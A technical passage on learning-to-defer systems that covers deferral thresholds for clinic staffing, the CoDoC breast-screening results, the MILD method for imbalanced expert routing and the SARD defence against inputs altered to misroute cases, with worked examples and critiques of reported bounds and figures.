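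In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) extend the idea to many experts with one shared model, which predicts each expert's correctness from a small set of that person's past answers. They simulated ten experts on CIFAR-10, each right about 80% of the time, and used as few as 20 answers from each. A joint model trained on the generated labels quickly approached the accuracy of one trained on complete expert labels.

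Filling in missing expert answers helps joint training more than staged training, because a joint loss needs an answer for every case, while a staged system needs only an estimate of the expert's accuracy, which the small model already provides. But turning that estimate into a definite answer loses information. Suppose the radiologist has a 70% chance of being right on some type of X-ray and the classifier has an 80% chance. The artificial answers would mark the radiologist as right every time, so a system trained on them would defer, raising the error from 20% to 30%. The joint softmax loss uses the expert's answer only to check whether it is correct, so designers can avoid this problem by replacing the 1 that marks a correct answer with the probability 0.70.

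## Running the rule: budgets, changed experts and router failures

A clinic that has trained a rejector still has to adjust it to the staff on duty, because its radiologists can read only a limited number of X-rays a day, and both they and the model will eventually change.

### Setting the threshold for a staffing limit

Suppose a clinic takes about 1,000 X-rays a day and its radiologists have time to read 150. To set the threshold, the clinic computes r(x) on 1,000 past X-rays not used in training and sorts the scores. If the 150th highest score is 0.083 and the 151st is 0.081, a threshold of 0.082, the 85th percentile, defers exactly 150 of them. The system then defers a new X-ray when r(x) is above 0.082 instead of above 0. The clinic can set the threshold without diagnoses or readings, so it can easily update it when its mix of patients changes.

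The threshold won't defer exactly 150 X-rays every day. Even with the same mix of patients, the daily number has a standard deviation of about 16, because both the day's X-rays and the validation set are random samples. To have a 95% chance of staying within 150 on a given day, the clinic should aim for about 125. With 20,000 validation images, it could aim for about 132. If the clinic can wait until the end of the day, it's easier to rank that day's X-rays and defer the top 150.

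### When a limit acts as a fee

Like Raghu and colleagues' budget, this limit acts as a penalty on each deferral. If r(x) is exactly e_h(x) − e_m(x), deferring the 150 cases with the highest scores prevents the most mistakes, and a penalty of c0 = 0.082 would lead to the same decisions. The threshold also gives the value of extra staff, since one more reading a day would prevent about 0.08 mistakes.

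The clinic shouldn't always use its full capacity. If the radiologist is more accurate than the model on only 90 of the 1,000 X-rays, deferring another 60 adds mistakes. The threshold should therefore never go below 0, or below c0 if each reading also has a fee.

All this assumes that the score ranks cases by the difference between the two error rates. A rejector trained on the cost-weighted loss ranks them by the ratio of the expected losses instead. Take two X-rays and one free reading:

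| X-ray | Model's error | Radiologist's error | Mistakes prevented by deferring | Ratio of losses, trained at c0 = 0 | Ratio of losses, trained at c0 = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 10.0 | 1.7 |

The radiologist should read A, but a rejector trained at c0 = 0 ranks B first. Both scores are above 0, and deferring both X-rays is correct when readings carry no penalty, so the rejector satisfies its guarantee. The guarantee covers the sign of each score but not the order of the positive scores.

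Soen and colleagues make the same point about consistency results, which typically hold for one deferral fee at a time. The safe method is to train rejectors at several fees and pick the one that defers 15% of cases at its own threshold, but this may mean training each from scratch. In their experiments, they instead moved the threshold of a single trained scorer. On clean data this worked about equally well for all the methods they compared, but label noise and specialist experts caused larger failures. On one set of pathology images, the two-stage loss of 2023 did well at deferral rates below about 30%, but at higher rates it did much worse than Soen and colleagues' method. A clinic that moves a threshold should therefore check the system's accuracy at the new deferral rate on labelled cases.

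### What to refit after a change

The amount of work depends on where the rule stores its knowledge of the fee, the expert and the classifier:

| What changes | Separate error estimates | Trained rejector | Multi-expert router |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fee | change one number | retrain on stored data | retrain on stored data |
| An expert | collect new answers and refit that expert's error estimate | collect new answers and retrain | collect that expert's answers and retrain |
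| The classifier | re-estimate its error | run it on the labelled cases and retrain | run it on the labelled cases and retrain |

If the clinic replaces its classifier, it can reuse the radiologist's readings of 1,000 past X-rays and only has to run the new model on the same images. But if its estimate of the radiologist's error takes the old model's embedding as input, the clinic must also refit that estimate from the stored readings or keep the old network running.

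Keeping the old rejector wastes readings even when the new model is better. Suppose the new model cuts the error on the example X-ray from 0.30 to 0.05. With c0 = 0.05, an old rejector that looks only at the image still defers the case, for an expected loss of 0.15, although keeping it would now give a loss of 0.05. After any of these changes, the clinic also has to reset the threshold, because the new scores may be on a different scale.

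A router can handle an absent expert without retraining, at least in the ideal case. If the senior radiologist in the earlier example is on leave, the system can ignore the radiologist's score and choose the trainee, who has the next highest. This is correct because removing one option doesn't change the order of the others. Adding a new expert is harder, since the router has no score for someone who wasn't included in its training.

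Live data are a poor basis for refitting because they include an expert's answer only when the system deferred to that expert. If the radiologist gets better at reading a kind of X-ray that the system always keeps, the clinic's records will never show the improvement. One remedy is to send the radiologist a random 2% of the X-rays that the system would keep, which uses about 17 of the 150 daily readings. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) proposes a router that keeps learning as experts join or leave and their reliability changes, using feedback only on the option it chose.

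### CoDoC: a rule fitted to one score

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), a preprint of a 2023 *Nature Medicine* paper, gives the full method and results for CoDoC. The diagnostic model reports disease when its confidence score z is above a cutoff, and CoDoC chooses the values of z for which the clinician decides instead.

The method aims for a high weighted average of sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the system catches), with weight λ, and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), with weight 1 − λ. Suppose the model's cutoff is 0.5, so it reports no disease for scores near 0.4. Suppose also that 6% of all diseased patients have a score near 0.4 and a clinician who reports disease, as do 2% of all healthy patients. Deferring the cases near 0.4 raises sensitivity by 6 percentage points and lowers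 specificity by 2. With λ = 0.5, the weighted average changes by 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 points, so the system should defer. With λ = 0.2, it changes by 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4 points, so the system should keep these cases.

CoDoC makes this calculation at every score. It uses kernel density estimation, a smoothing method, to estimate four distributions of z, one for each combination of diagnosis and clinician's opinion. The smoothing matters when there are few cases, because a direct search for the best thresholds often finds many that do equally well on the tuning data. On large tuning sets the two approaches gave nearly identical results, but CoDoC did better on a US dataset that had only 26 cancers for tuning.

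#### Results in breast screening

The UK test set contained mammograms from 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Two readers had examined each mammogram, with a third opinion where needed. The table gives sensitivity, then specificity, as percentages for this test and two in the United States.

| Test | Clinicians | Model alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, one reader, tuned for specificity | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 64.4 / 96.5 |
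| UK, double reading, tuned for sensitivity | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 95.1 |
| UK, double reading, tuned for specificity | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| New US site, tuned for sensitivity | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 56.9 / 87.5 |
| US, another developer's model | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |

The clearest UK result is in the third row, where CoDoC matched or beat double reading on both measures and cut readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The rounded specificities imply about 20% fewer false positives, a little less than the 25% that Dvijotham and colleagues report.

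In the second row, CoDoC would find about one more cancer per 2,000 women but raise about 20 more false alarms. The lower specificity counts as "non-inferior" because the study allowed a margin of five percentage points. The claim that CoDoC with a single reader is superior to double reading relies on the same margin. That version needed only 0.15 readings per woman, but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower than double reading, or about one more missed cancer per 2,000 women.

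The test set in the last row had only about 30 cancers. Detecting one more or one fewer changes the sensitivity by more than three points, so the gain in specificity is much better established than the equal sensitivity.

#### New readers and a new site

The UK rule also worked for readers whose opinions it was not trained on. It improved sensitivity, specificity or both for each of them, with average gains of 5.4 points in sensitivity and 0.9 points in specificity. A clinic may therefore not need to refit such a rule for each new reader, as long as new readers resemble those in the training data.

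Dvijotham and colleagues refitted only the deferral rule for the new US site, using 8,783 local cases with 139 cancers. The unchanged diagnostic model did worse there than in the UK, but the combined system beat both the model and the local readers with 55% fewer readings. They also report success after tuning on only 40 local cases. A random sample of 40 would contain less than one cancer on average, so they presumably selected cases to include more cancers.

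#### Where the score runs out

For tuberculosis, the study tested CoDoC with five commercial models on chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three centres in Dhaka, using a lab test as the reference. CoDoC raised specificity by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 points over three of the models and required one reading for every three or four patients. It did not improve on the two best models.

Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether any rule based on the score could have done so. They allowed up to ten separate deferral bands and fitted them directly to the test data, which makes the rule look better than it would on new cases. Even so, it barely improved on the two models. A clinic can run the same check on its own past cases before it builds anything. But the limit applies only to rules that use the score alone. A rejector that also uses the image might still identify X-rays on which the radiologist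 does better.

#### Limits of the historical data

The readers in the historical UK data read ordinary lists, in which about 16 women in 1,000 had cancer. Under CoDoC they would see fewer cases and would know that these were chosen because the model was unreliable on them. That could make them more careful or quicker to recall a patient. The study also assumed that clinicians don't see the model's output, but many clinics use such models as assistants. A radiologist looking for tuberculosis may also notice other diseases, which the evaluation did not count. Dvijotham and colleagues call for prospective studies, in which clinicians would work with the system on new patients.

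### Routers that neglect the rarer expert

A router with several experts can fail by sending nearly every case to the same one. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies routing when one expert is best on most cases. The few cases that suit a specialist then contribute little to the average training loss, much as a rare disease does when most patients in a classifier's training data are healthy.

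Their method, MILD, changes the two-stage loss of 2023 in two ways. First, it weights each option by the sum of the other options' costs, which for two options is the cost weighting described earlier. Second, it gives each option k its own scale t_k and divides that option's lead over the others by t_k. With two options, a lead d of the first over the second and weights w_1 and w_2, the loss is

w_1 · φ(d / t_1) + w_2 · φ(−d / t_2),

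where φ is the same logistic loss as before. A smaller scale makes the loss steeper, so a misrouted case has more influence. The theory suggests making t_k proportional to the cube root of the number of cases that suit option k. For a 90/10 split, the generalist's scale is then about 2.1 times the specialist's, and near the boundary each of the specialist's cases pulls about twice as hard.

#### A guarantee that fails with unequal scales

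Cortes and colleagues state that, for a router free to be any function and for any positive scales, the excess deferral loss is at most √(2z), where z is the excess surrogate loss. This can't be true when the scales differ. Suppose the generalist errs with probability 0.10 on some type of X-ray and the specialist with probability 0.15. The weights are then 0.15 for the generalist and 0.10 for the specialist. At d = 0, the pulls toward the generalist and the specialist are proportional to 0.15/2.1 = 0.07 and 0.10/1 = 0.10, so the surrogate loss is lowest when the router picks the specialist. The excess surrogate loss is then 0, but the excess deferral loss is 0.05.

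The unequal scales therefore bias the router towards the rarer expert on close decisions. They do no harm when only one expert is ever right on a given type of case, as in most of the tests.

#### Tests on images and language models

In the most unbalanced image test, one expert covered 90% of the classes and the other the remaining 10%. There was no fee, so the deferral loss was the error rate.

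| Dataset | Error, 2023 loss | Error, MILD | Sent to specialist, 2023 loss | Sent to specialist, MILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.8% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| SVHN | 7.8% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 10.0% |

Cortes and colleagues describe these experts as networks trained mainly on their own classes, but the 1.9% error on CIFAR-100 is hard to reconcile with that. It looks more like the result of simulated experts who are perfect on their own classes. In their milder 70/20/10 test with trained experts, MILD's error on CIFAR-100 was 42.7%, against 43.7% for the 2023 loss. That test is probably the better guide to what a user would gain.

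They also routed school mathematics and history questions among three language models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 7, 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters. Without fees, the 2023 loss sent 99.6% of questions to the largest model and had an error of 0.438. MILD sent 83.3% to the largest model, close to the 82.2% for which that model was the best choice. MILD's error was 0.425, a small improvement given the standard deviation of 0.080 across runs. If a router can't identify which questions suit the smaller models, sending everything to the largest is the right decision, even though the shares then differ from the ideal.

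With fees of 1.0 for the largest model, 0.6 for the middle one and 0.1 for the smallest, the rule trained with the 2023 loss sent every question to the smallest model, for a deferral loss of 0.928. MILD sent 17.9% of questions to the largest model and 8.3% to the middle one, for a reported loss of 0.813. Some improvement is plausible, but these fees can't produce one this large on the same questions. A correct answer from the largest model has a loss of 1.0 and a wrong one from the smallest has a loss of 1.1, so switching a question to the largest model lowers its loss by at most 0.1. Switching to the middle model lowers it by at most 0.5. Together, MILD's switches could lower the average loss by no more than 0.06, to about 0.87.

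To check any router for neglect, the clinic can compare it on a labelled validation set with a rule that always picks the most common expert. It then looks at the cases where a specialist was right and that expert was wrong. If those cases have something visible in common and the router still misses them, rescaling the loss is worth trying.

### Inputs altered to misroute cases

An attacker may also cause misrouting on purpose. A rejector is usually a neural network, and changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can alter a neural network's output. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) consider attackers who want to send cases to an unsuitable expert and attackers who want to send more cases to one particular expert, for instance one who earns a fee for each case.

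Their defence, SARD, trains the router so that small alterations barely change its scores. For one expert, let M(x) be the largest change in r(x) that any permitted alteration can cause. SARD adds a multiple of M(x) to the loss on each case, regardless of which option the case favours. On the example X-ray, the ideal score at c0 = 0.05 is 0.69. If M(x) is 0.5, no permitted alteration can bring the score down to 0, so the system still defers. If M(x) is 0.8, an alteration may reverse the decision. The size of the penalty must be tuned, because a router whose scores hardly change is also less able to separate similar cases.

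#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers the worst-case deferral loss, where an attacker may alter every case within the permitted size. Montreuil and colleagues first analyse a loss that is harder to minimise than SARD's. If the minimizability gaps are 0, the excess worst-case loss is at most the classifier's excess loss plus a constant times the router's excess training loss. For the logistic version, the published constant is log 2 (0.69), but it should be 1/log 2 (1.44), because a wrong route that adds 1 to the deferral loss may add only 0.69 to the training loss.

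SARD replaces this loss with a smoother one that is never smaller, and its bound compares the smoother loss with the lowest value of the original. A gap remains even when training succeeds. On the example X-ray, the smoother loss can't fall below 0.286, while the original can reach 0.104. The bound therefore allows an excess of (0.286 − 0.104) × 1.44 = 0.26, although always keeping this X-ray would add only 0.15. The theory gives a reason to train this way, but the evidence that SARD works comes from experiments.

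#### Accuracy with and without altered inputs

Montreuil and colleagues compared SARD with earlier two-stage methods on three tasks: classifying CIFAR-100 images, predicting California house prices and detecting objects in Pascal VOC photographs. The CIFAR-100 task had three simulated experts, one of them weak. Higher scores are better except for house prices, where lower is better.

| Task and measure | Router | Unaltered | Altered to misroute | Altered to reach one expert (worst case) |
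|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | earlier method | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| House prices, error | earlier method | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| House prices, error | SARD | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Pascal VOC, average precision | earlier method | 44.4 | 9.7 | 17.4 |
| Pascal VOC, average precision | SARD | 43.9 | 39.0 | 39.5 |

SARD's protection lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, with the largest loss, 5.8 percentage points, on CIFAR-100. Against alterations that aim only to misroute, SARD gives the higher overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 once more than about 15% of images are altered. On Pascal VOC the break-even share is below 2%. A hospital whose images come straight from its own scanners has little reason to give up 5.8 points, but a public service that accepts uploads from strangers might. Average accuracy can also understate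 the harm, since an attacker may alter only the few cases where a wrong decision matters most.

The tests altered only the router's input and assumed that the classifier and the experts would answer as they would on the original input. In practice, an altered image may also cause the frozen classifier to make a mistake, and a robust router that leaves the case with the classifier would then return the wrong answer. Montreuil and colleagues leave that problem to defences for each model, which the model's owner has to build before freezing it.
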